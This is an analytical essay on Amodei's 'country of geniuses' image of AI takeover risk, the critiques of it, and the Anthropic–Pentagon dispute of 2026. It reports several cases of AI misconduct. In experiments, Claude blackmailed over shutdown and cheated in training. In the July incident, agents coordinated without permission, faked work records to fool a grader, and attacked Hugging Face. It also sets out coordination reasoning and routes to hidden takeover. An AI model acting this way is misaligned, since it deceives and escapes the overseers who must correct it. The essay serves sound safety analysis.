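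Of these, disarming the defender is technically the hardest. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives about 65% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the attacker needs a 99% chance of finding each one. But a new kind of sensor might well find all of them or none, in which case the attacker has a 90% chance of finding the whole fleet. Having to trust such an estimate without a full test ought to make attackers cautious, unless their AI persuades them that it is sound. Amodei mentions in the same footnote that the two sides may judge the deterrent differently, a worry he discussed further with Patel a few weeks later.

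The drone swarm and the mocked deterrent belong to the scenario in which a state owns the geniuses. Amodei brings up nuclear weapons only in that scenario, which makes sense because there may be nothing to aim at if the geniuses act on their own. Their datacenters could quite possibly be in the adviser's own country, and an American president could hardly deter geniuses running in a datacenter in New Carlisle, Indiana, by threatening to bomb the state. Threatening to cut off their electricity would be more useful, if the government knew in time that it needed to.

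All this supports the claim that a takeover is possible. Amodei claims little more than that when he discusses deterrence, saying only that the stakes are too high to rely on it. Whether the geniuses would *try* is a separate question, which he calls the key one. The image of a country is much less useful for answering it, because advisers judge a foreign government's intentions from its history, speeches and troop movements, and a newly trained model has no such record.

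### Would it try?

Amodei rejects two answers. One, which he attributes to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, is that AI models do what people train them to do, so they have no more source of dangerous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei responds by listing behaviors that developers have already seen in their models, including obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating.

Three of Amodei's examples are experiments on Claude, Anthropic's model. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, they told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same. In the third, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated,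 then began to behave destructively in other ways. He says this was because Claude had concluded it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could to help them understand the environments, so cheating no longer conflicted with being good.

Critics have called such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. That is a good answer for the cheating experiment, which used the environments in which Anthropic actually trains its models. It is a weaker answer for the blackmail experiment, which tested how a trained model would behave at work. Realism matters there, especially because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating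 it. The artificial tests could therefore be too pessimistic about some models and too optimistic about others, but they are enough to refute the view that nothing can go wrong.

Amodei also rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seize power. As he reconstructs the argument for it, a model trained on many tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, learns to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. It seeks power either for its own sake or as a step in every plan, and goes on doing so in the real world at people's expense. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says the argument assumes that a model pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal" by whatever means work best. Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they train on, and that later training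 mostly selects among these.

Mowshowitz calls this a clear strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the pessimistic view, who replied that he and others talked about an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the mechanics easier to explain. Yudkowsky says an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would behave the same way. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that Amodei never says whom he is answering. Stewart also discussed the essay with Liron Shapira in a video, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, which has a segment called "The 'Inevitability' Strawman".

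Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. Suppose an AI divides its resources R among several things it values, giving x₁ to the first, x₂ to the second and so on. It tries to maximize w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + …, where each w is the importance of a thing and each f is how much of it the resources produce. A larger R gives a better total as long as more resources would improve at least one term. Adding more goals doesn't change that, and if anything makes it less likely that the AI will ever have enough, so it doesn't matter whether the goal is "single" or "narrow".

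The calculation assumes a coherent AI, one that weighs everything on one scale and chooses its actions by their results, and Anthropic's research calls that assumption into question. A model that writes code because it has learned to behave as a good programmer behaves might understand that more power would help and still not go after it. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that followed rules or cultivated virtues would also find power useful, and he expects a sufficiently advanced system to "get over" its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally. Evidence about the characters of current models can't refute that prediction, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet, but he doesn't give much evidence for it either. Amodei concedes part of the point when he says that models become more coherent as developers train them for longer tasks.

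The charge that nobody believes in inevitability is only partly fair. Mowshowitz writes that it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some instances will become misaligned in ways that help them spread. But he denies that disaster is certain whatever people do, and thinks that if it is avoided, that will be because people acted wisely to prevent it. Amodei rejects inevitability and also denies that misalignment is probable on theoretical grounds. Arguing over the word "inevitable" lets both sides avoid their real disagreement, which is about how likely things are to go wrong if developers carry on roughly as they are.

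Amodei himself thinks training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and focused, and that some of those will be destructive. Models are trained on a lot of fiction in which AIs rebel. They might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for what they do to animals, or conclude that they are in a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player. A model might also seek power because it has taken on the character of someone who enjoys power. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk with "a measurable probability", but gives no estimate of that probability.

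Stewart accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had said that people should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they weren't. Now Amodei wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before governments took much more significant action. The two statements aren't quite comparable, because a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter rule than it wants a government to impose on everyone. But the thought experiment supports Stewart. Security officials usually plan around what another country can do, because its intentions can change much faster than its forces. An adviser who believed that 50 million geniuses had a fairly good shot at taking over the world wouldn't wait for proof that they intended to.

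### The dangerous owners

Amodei ranks "in order of severity" the actors he worries could control the country. His criteria are their access to AI, political power and history of repression.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely to suffer. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have laws to stop them from using their armies and intelligence services against their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these laws. Some democracies are already weakening them. Third are undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, whose governments could seize the datacenters and the AI running in them but couldn't develop it further. AI companies come last,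 and Amodei finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them because he runs one.

Mowshowitz notes drily that AI companies are only fourth on Amodei's list. Judged by access to AI, they should be first, because a company already has everything a host government would have to seize and can also train the next model. Amodei ranks them low because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Yet when he discusses a hostile country of AIs, he argues that geniuses with no territory, army or bodies could still take over the world. If they could do it for themselves, they could do it at least as easily for a company that gave them orders and supplied their electricity. Ranking companies low therefore has to depend on their intentions, or on law enforcement noticing in time. Amodei does say that much of what a company would have to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious, and that ordinary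 corporate governance isn't adequate for AI companies. This is a reason to watch them closely, but it doesn't obviously make them safer than a minor autocracy with a big datacenter.

China's place at the top doesn't follow from the thought experiment either. Amodei asks the reader to advise "a major state" and doesn't say which. An adviser in Beijing could ask the same five questions and conclude that the country of geniuses is being built in America, by companies that openly intend to help democracies outmatch China. Mowshowitz remarks that the United States is presumably the state most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei could reply that a democracy with this power would still be better than a dictatorship with it, and many readers will agree. But he would have to compare forms of government to reach that judgement, and he needs it before he can tell the adviser whose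 side to take.

### Remedies and what they rest on

Amodei proposes measures against each danger. An adviser might recommend some of them against a foreign country, but most of them also depend on a premise that the image doesn't contain.

| Measure | Support in the image of a country | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or datacenters | A rival with fewer inhabitants is weaker | The inhabitants run on hardware that America and its allies control |
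| Supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence services | Only a comparable country can match one | Democracies are safer owners |
| Ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home | An owner can turn a weapon inwards | Courts and legislatures can still restrain the government |
| Train the model's character and examine its inner workings | None | The developer makes the inhabitants and can look inside them |
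| Filter out help with biological weapons | Terrorists might hire mercenaries | The work passes through a company that can check it |
| Require large developers to disclose risks and tests | None | Evidence of danger will appear in time to act on it |
| Tax the gains progressively | A very productive trading partner | The owners are within reach of the tax office |

Amodei's main defence against a hostile country is to shape its population's character. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out the values and character it should have, and his goal for 2026 was a Claude that almost never goes against its spirit. Anthropic's researchers also try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, and can use this to look for deception before a release. Of his proposals, these bear most directly on whether the geniuses would want to take over. A government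 can't do either to a foreign population, and both are possible here only because the geniuses are a company's product. Amodei doesn't propose an adviser's usual first step towards a new country, which is to open talks and find out what it would accept.

The measures against terrorists suit a business that rents out AI better than they suit a country. Anthropic runs a second AI system that blocks answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Competitors could save that money by going without such filters, so Amodei thinks the law may eventually have to require them. He also supports requiring companies that make genetic material to order to screen those orders, which would help even if nobody ever built a country of geniuses. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 such suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

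Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and propaganda clear violations of this rule. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because Ukraine or Taiwan might need them, so he asks for great caution with both and for more than a handful of people to have "fingers on the button".

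Disclosure laws are a modest answer to the most serious threat in a century. Amodei supported two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and hopes they will produce the evidence to justify stricter and more precise rules. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who directs an AI programme at the University of Texas, approves of this approach in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026). He has testified to legislators and thinks they are rushing into rules with little evidence. He would go further and give AI laws an expiry date. He also warns that Amodei loses sight of the difference between powerful AI and "boring AI", so someone who reads only an excerpt might want to regulate an ordinary program like a hostile power. He advises some scepticism because Amodei has so much money at stake.

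Frazier's approval and Mowshowitz's frustration both come from a mismatch between Amodei's thought experiment and his remedies. The remedies suit a technology whose dangers nobody has yet established, and Amodei says he isn't claiming the dangers are certain or even likely. In the thought experiment, the country already exists, which removes that uncertainty. Readers who take the image seriously will find the remedies too weak. Others may think the remedies are about right but wonder why Amodei needed the image.

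The thought experiment also leaves out the decision to build the country. The country simply appears, so the adviser can only react. In reality, a few companies, including Amodei's, would build it, and a government could ask them to wait. Amodei considers stopping, or even slowing down substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that others would soon build it, and that autocracies would carry on even if every democracy stopped. He sees room only for a slight slowdown, using the few years' lead that chip controls might provide. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't even discuss preparing the means to slow down in case it becomes necessary.

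Amodei argues that AI is too valuable, economically and militarily, for autocracies to give up, and that nobody could enforce an agreement. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where he thinks global restraint has some chance because even dictatorships don't want a massive attack. But they presumably don't want a hostile country of geniuses either. The difference may be that a state would give up far more by renouncing powerful AI than by renouncing biological weapons. That depends on how likely its rulers think they are to lose control of the AI, and Amodei hasn't given a probability for losing control.

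## What the word "country" assumes

The image of a country implies that the geniuses have human-like motives, though Amodei concedes they may not. It also implies four other things: a stable population, a single policy, a location abroad, and inhabitants who are people, whom other countries may not treat however they like. An AI company's datacenter may not have any of these features, and whether it has each one affects what a national security adviser should do.

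### A population that won't stay the same size

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the geniuses would at once start building better AI. He expects that the country would also quickly solve robotics, get more work out of each chip and develop other new technologies. He therefore thinks it is mostly a mistake to ask what the country would do over several years in a "steady state", because the point of no return would already have passed. He credits a similar criticism to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who objects that Amodei follows AI up to the level of geniuses and then writes as though progress mostly stopped there.

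One reader raised this objection on LessWrong, where the essay appeared under its subtitle, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. The reader argued that fifty million geniuses at ten times human speed make a good film plot because humanity could plausibly overcome them, but that fifty *trillion* "supergeniuses" in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times as fast as people, would make humanity "a rounding error". The reader found it "incredibly suspicious" that the challenge would come exactly when AI is the size of a country, rather than earlier, when it is still weak, or later, when nothing can be done.

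The larger number is more plausible than it sounds. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. Suppose this holds for running models as well as training them, the number of chips stays the same, and the geniuses make efficiency research s times faster. After a year, the same chips could run 4^s times as many geniuses. If s is 2, 50 million become 800 million. If s is 10, the speedup Aschenbrenner expected, 4^10 is about a million, and 50 million become about 50 trillion. Efficiency gains would probably run out long before a millionfold improvement, but nobody knows where, and until they did, the population would double every 18 days.

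Other readers defended the country-sized scale. One wrote that the numbers aren't arbitrary, because existing hardware plans imply roughly millions of instances running at a moderate multiple of human speed. That is true of the "millions" in Amodei's definition, which he ties to the clusters projected for about 2027, but less true of 50 million. The same reader argued that the main route to trillions of AIs in space passes through a stage about as hard to handle as the country, so if people can't cope with the country, it doesn't matter whether they could have coped with the trillions. The reader added that if the geniuses cooperate, they can help decide whether the trillions should ever exist. A single system might improve itself so fast that it skips this stage, but the reader thought many of the same precautions would help in that case too.

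Another reader pointed to *AI 2027*, where the danger begins with Agent-3 or Agent-4. About 400,000 copies, thinking 79 times as fast as people, then work out how to make the next generation obey either a committee of humans or Agent-4 itself. Together they do the work of about 32 million people. In that scenario, too, the decisive moment comes when the AI population is about the size of a country.

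Amodei's own defence is that the limits he described in 2024, such as slow experiments, also constrain intelligence above the level of a genius. In The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, an interview with Ross Douthat, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much better than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. He allowed that extra intelligence keeps helping for a long time in chess or Go.

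Readers of the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* weren't convinced. One argued that the variation among people suggests the useful limit of intelligence is a long way above us, since people differ enormously in ability although all their brains weigh about three pounds and run on 20 watts. The same reader accepted that even a superintelligence would need to do experiments, because you can't work out how a particular animal works from the laws of physics, but expected it to need far fewer than we do. Nobody has measured how many it would need, so the readers and Amodei are both guessing.

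Amodei limited this defence in the same interview, saying that an AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. The slow pace he expects is the pace at which AI can improve *our* society humanely. This is a reason to expect a friendly country to change things gradually, but it offers little reassurance to an adviser worried about a hostile one.

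One reader suggested that Amodei leaves anything beyond the country of geniuses to future people and AIs because he feels responsible only for what he plans to build. That division of work makes sense if the country stage lasts long enough for someone to do the rest. The country is a reasonable stage to examine first, since later stages depend on how it goes, but it is a poor basis for a plan because it may not last. If s is 10 and the adviser takes six months to write the assessment, the population will have doubled ten times by the time it is finished.

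### One policy or millions of errands

Amodei's first question to the adviser is what the country intends, as if it had one set of intentions. His definition of powerful AI is more careful because it also allows each copy to work on something unrelated, which is how most customers use AI today. One instance might draft a lawsuit while another, running on the same chips, drafts the defence. Amodei also says that models show different personalities in different circumstances, so even copies of one model may lack the common goals that the word "country" implies.

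Real countries don't have a single will by nature either. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man", an image the historian Jill Lepore takes up in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. According to *人造国家* (俞, 2026), a review in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Lepore sees no conceptual difference between Hobbes's artificial man and today's robots and AI. Hobbes's artificial man can act as one because its members have a sovereign who decides for them. Instances in a datacenter have no sovereign except the datacenter's operator, so to act together against the operator they would have to organise themselves.

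Mowshowitz thinks they would find this easy, because most would be instances of the same model and all would probably be good at decision theory, the study of rational choice. An instance could, for example, treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Suppose an instance loses c by helping another and gains b if the other helps it, and the two make the same choice with probability q. An instance that helps can expect qb − c, while one that refuses can expect (1 − q)b, so helping is better if (2q − 1)b > c.

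If help is worth three times what the helper gives up, helping makes sense only when q is more than two thirds. For identical copies in identical positions, q is close to 1. If the other's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, q is one half and there is no reason to help. Many philosophers reject this way of reasoning because one instance's choice doesn't *cause* the other's. Even if the reasoning is right, q for instances doing different jobs for different customers would fall somewhere between one half and 1, and we can't work out where from the theory.

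### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, some instances organised themselves without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents (instances that carry out tasks with software tools) on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into that way, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of the others and started leaving messages.

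OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what followed. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

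The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the data they could already produce.

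The agents were very good at acting together. The main message board began with one agent's request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An agent with a much larger computing budget then took over the founder's notes and gave out hundreds of jobs. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, though they still sometimes conflicted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

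People in large groups often free-ride, leaving the sacrifices to others. Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that these agents didn't. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers ended their own runs early. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), other agents asked one to accept "permadeath", and a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds".

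Mowshowitz's theory predicts this kind of behaviour from near-identical copies, but the agents' recorded reasoning suggests simpler causes. They wrote about helping their "peers" and about how useful the results would be to the group. One agent that Axios quotes recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may also have treated one another's messages as instructions. Conformity and obedience may have been enough to cause the behaviour, and they need much less intelligence than decision theory.

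This unity was limited. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, presumably because most of the others never found it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, mentions that at least one agent that learned of the attack judged it malicious and refused to take part. Such refusals were rare, and Axios adds that only a handful of agents even considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

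The agents were easier to stop than a state would be. A state has police to enforce its orders, territory to defend and officials who can replace one another. The agents' coordinators seem to have relied on persuasion, and all the agents ran on someone else's machines. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as most important to the attack had stopped. The investigators don't know why this happened, but they suspect an outside process. The attack faded, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

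In one way, though, they were harder to get rid of than a state. On 6 July, OpenAI had replaced the system carrying an earlier set of messages, erasing them all. Two days later, newly launched agents had set up two more message boards, apparently without knowing about the old one. Destroying a government usually gets rid of it for some time, but the tendency to organise was in the model, so it came back with every new batch of copies.

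The picture of an organised society may also be exaggerated. Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators worry that it made the agents look better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that it lied. The stories of leadership and sacrifice depend on the model's judgements much more than the number of messages does.

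To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research. The "halfway" is only an impression, since there is no scale to measure it. Her better argument is that these agents hardly tried to hide from people. They worked hard to fake the records of their actions, but only to deceive the grader, and they could have used the same skills against human investigators.

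The incident suggests that instances can form a common policy within hours if they share a model, a problem and a way to communicate. It doesn't support the idea that sharing a datacenter is enough. The agents had many different tasks, but all of them expected the same grader. Millions of instances working for different customers have less in common, although the same developer trains and monitors them all, which might be enough to produce a common policy. An adviser would learn more by finding out which instances can communicate with one another than by treating them all as one country with a single goal.

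### At home and over several years

Companies such as Amodei's are building the country, so it won't really materialize abroad. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* summarizes his fears, then adds that his company "will continue to develop AI, by the way". Hagens, in *A Country of Geniuses*, finds the image useful but wants to add some of what it leaves out, including the incentives of the world AI is entering. Unlike a real country, this one would appear because investors expect it to make money.

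Amodei's answer to calls to slow AI down is that others would build it anyway. A reader on LessWrong asked why he rejects "doomerism" about AI but accepts it about efforts to slow AI down. He thinks AI is too hard to predict for anyone to be sure that it will turn against us, yet he seems almost sure that governments can't agree to slow down. The reader also asked whether a coalition could bargain with its rivals, and how much a serious accident would change their minds. The challenge is fair, because international agreements are at least as hard to predict as AI systems.

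The reader also estimated how much a government freeze on the computing power used for the largest training runs would delay some dangerous level of AI. Suppose that this computing power grows by a factor of h each year, and that efficiency improves by a factor of a. Under a freeze, progress would continue through efficiency alone, and the time left before the dangerous level would grow from T to T(1 + ln h/ln a). Using Epoch AI's estimates, an h of 4 to 5 and an a of 3, the reader found that a freeze would extend five years to about twelve. With Amodei's figure of 4 for a, it would extend them to about ten.

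If the geniuses are already at work and make efficiency research ten times faster, a is 4^10 and the same freeze adds only about 11% to the remaining time. An adviser who waits for the country to appear before recommending a freeze therefore loses most of the benefit.

Another reader doubted that governments could enforce a slowdown for more than five to ten years, because developers could disguise AI systems by spreading them over many sites. The first reader replied that spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and that chip factories are hard to hide. This suggests that China and the United States could enforce a freeze, though it doesn't show that either would agree to one.

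Amodei has a good reason to make the country appear overnight. He wants to alarm people, many of whom have watched AI improve month by month and got used to it. Anyone who would be alarmed by 50 million geniuses arriving overnight should also be alarmed if they arrive over three years. But by his own account they are arriving gradually. He describes AI speeding up Anthropic's research a little more each month, and in his interview with Patel he discusses how AI will spread through the economy. Gradual arrival gives governments warnings, and they had one in July 2026, from agents well short of Amodei's definition.

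An AI population at home is also much easier to watch than a foreign one. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, which no intelligence service gets from a foreign cabinet. But this access only helps if someone uses it. OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and on 4 July heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI restarted its experiments three days after the outage.

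Foreignness is the most misleading implication of the word "country" because it directs the adviser's attention abroad, when the companies building the country may be subject to laws that the adviser's own government can change.

### What people would owe a country of geniuses

Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million *people*. His five questions are all about what they might do to us or what someone might do with them. He doesn't ask what we may do to them, which would be a strange omission if they really were people. They would work without pay for whoever rented them, and their owner could end any of them at any moment. Amodei calls the obedient version a country of mercenaries. If the geniuses had the moral standing of people, "slaves" would be more accurate, since mercenaries are paid and can usually leave.

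Lepore approaches servitude through the history of machines. According to 俞, the first half of her book examines the wish to control everything, and the second half looks at the robot as a slave. Lepore writes about the artificial state in general, and the robots she discusses come mostly from science fiction. 俞 isn't sure whether to call Claude "he", "she" or "it".

Nobody has shown that the geniuses, which are software, can suffer, but Amodei told The New York Times that Anthropic doesn't know whether its models are conscious, isn't sure what it would mean for a model to be conscious, and is open to the idea that one could be. Calling the instances a country doesn't settle the question, because "genius" only describes what they can do, and an instance could prove theorems without anything ever being good or bad for it.

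In an ordinary country it is clear who the inhabitants are, but even someone who was sure that the geniuses mattered morally would have to decide how many of them there are. An operator who makes every instance ten times faster on the same hardware has to shut down at least nine tenths of them. If each instance has the standing of a citizen, this routine adjustment is a mass killing. If the standing belongs to the model instead, the country has one inhabitant, and the adjustment may not harm it.

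The July incident has already raised this question on a small scale. A LessWrong reader asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, to set a precedent of honouring and remembering virtuous agents. But that agent was probably a copy of the same model as most of the attackers. Honouring it makes sense if an instance can deserve credit separately from its model. Otherwise, the credit for its refusal belongs to the same model that is to blame for several hundred attacks.

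The agents sounded human. One greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and Cotra thought they pressured one another into sacrifices in a very human way. But models learn from human writing, so they might write like this whether or not they felt anything. Their behaviour was less human than their language. Few people would give up their lives to help strangers pass an exam, but an agent with little budget left had much less to lose than a person would, because its run would soon have ended anyway and other copies of its model would carry on.

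Whatever their moral standing, the agents had aims, which an adviser can take into account when deciding how to respond. A foreign power usually wants something that is hard to concede, such as land or influence. These agents wanted to get past a check that didn't exist. If OpenAI had told them there was no check and they had believed it, most of them would have had no reason to attack anyone.

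## Who commands the country: Anthropic and the Pentagon (2026)

When Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic was already negotiating with the Pentagon over what Claude may do in war. Five weeks later, the American government called Anthropic a risk to national security. The dispute was about contract terms for models well short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. But some commentators concluded that if a company has something as powerful as a nation, a government has to treat the company as a rival power.

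### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

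That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording.

Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February and using the administration's name for the Defense Department, he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He didn't object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which he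 thought might prove critical to national defence, but he didn't consider today's AI reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable, and the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. A defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile. According to Futurism, the official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations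 beyond its usage policy.

### The ultimatum and the label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

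On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label about an hour later. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered work unrelated to defence.

Congress created the supply chain risk label in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems. The law defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". According to Amodei, the government had never applied the label to an American company.

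Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, after the announcements. He warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

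### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, the one from 2010 and another from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Early commentators expected Anthropic to win. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the label "political theater" that wouldn't hold up in court, and they were right about one of the two cases.

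In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond, and misused the 2010 law. She held that the law is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also noted that the government's explanation had changed. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government said instead that it feared a future version might arrive "poisoned". Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

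The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which in April refused to suspend the label during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's technology during a war. Their order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gives Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the label, whereas Judge Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism. The difference matters because a government may stop buying from a company that rejects its terms but may not punish one for criticizing it publicly.

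On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had seen no evidence of malice and called the supply chain risk label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

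In practice, the Pentagon was able to keep the label throughout because the California ruling didn't cover the 2018 law. By September it was about to move its last classified work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials from both parties. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from defence work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

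### A company as a rival power

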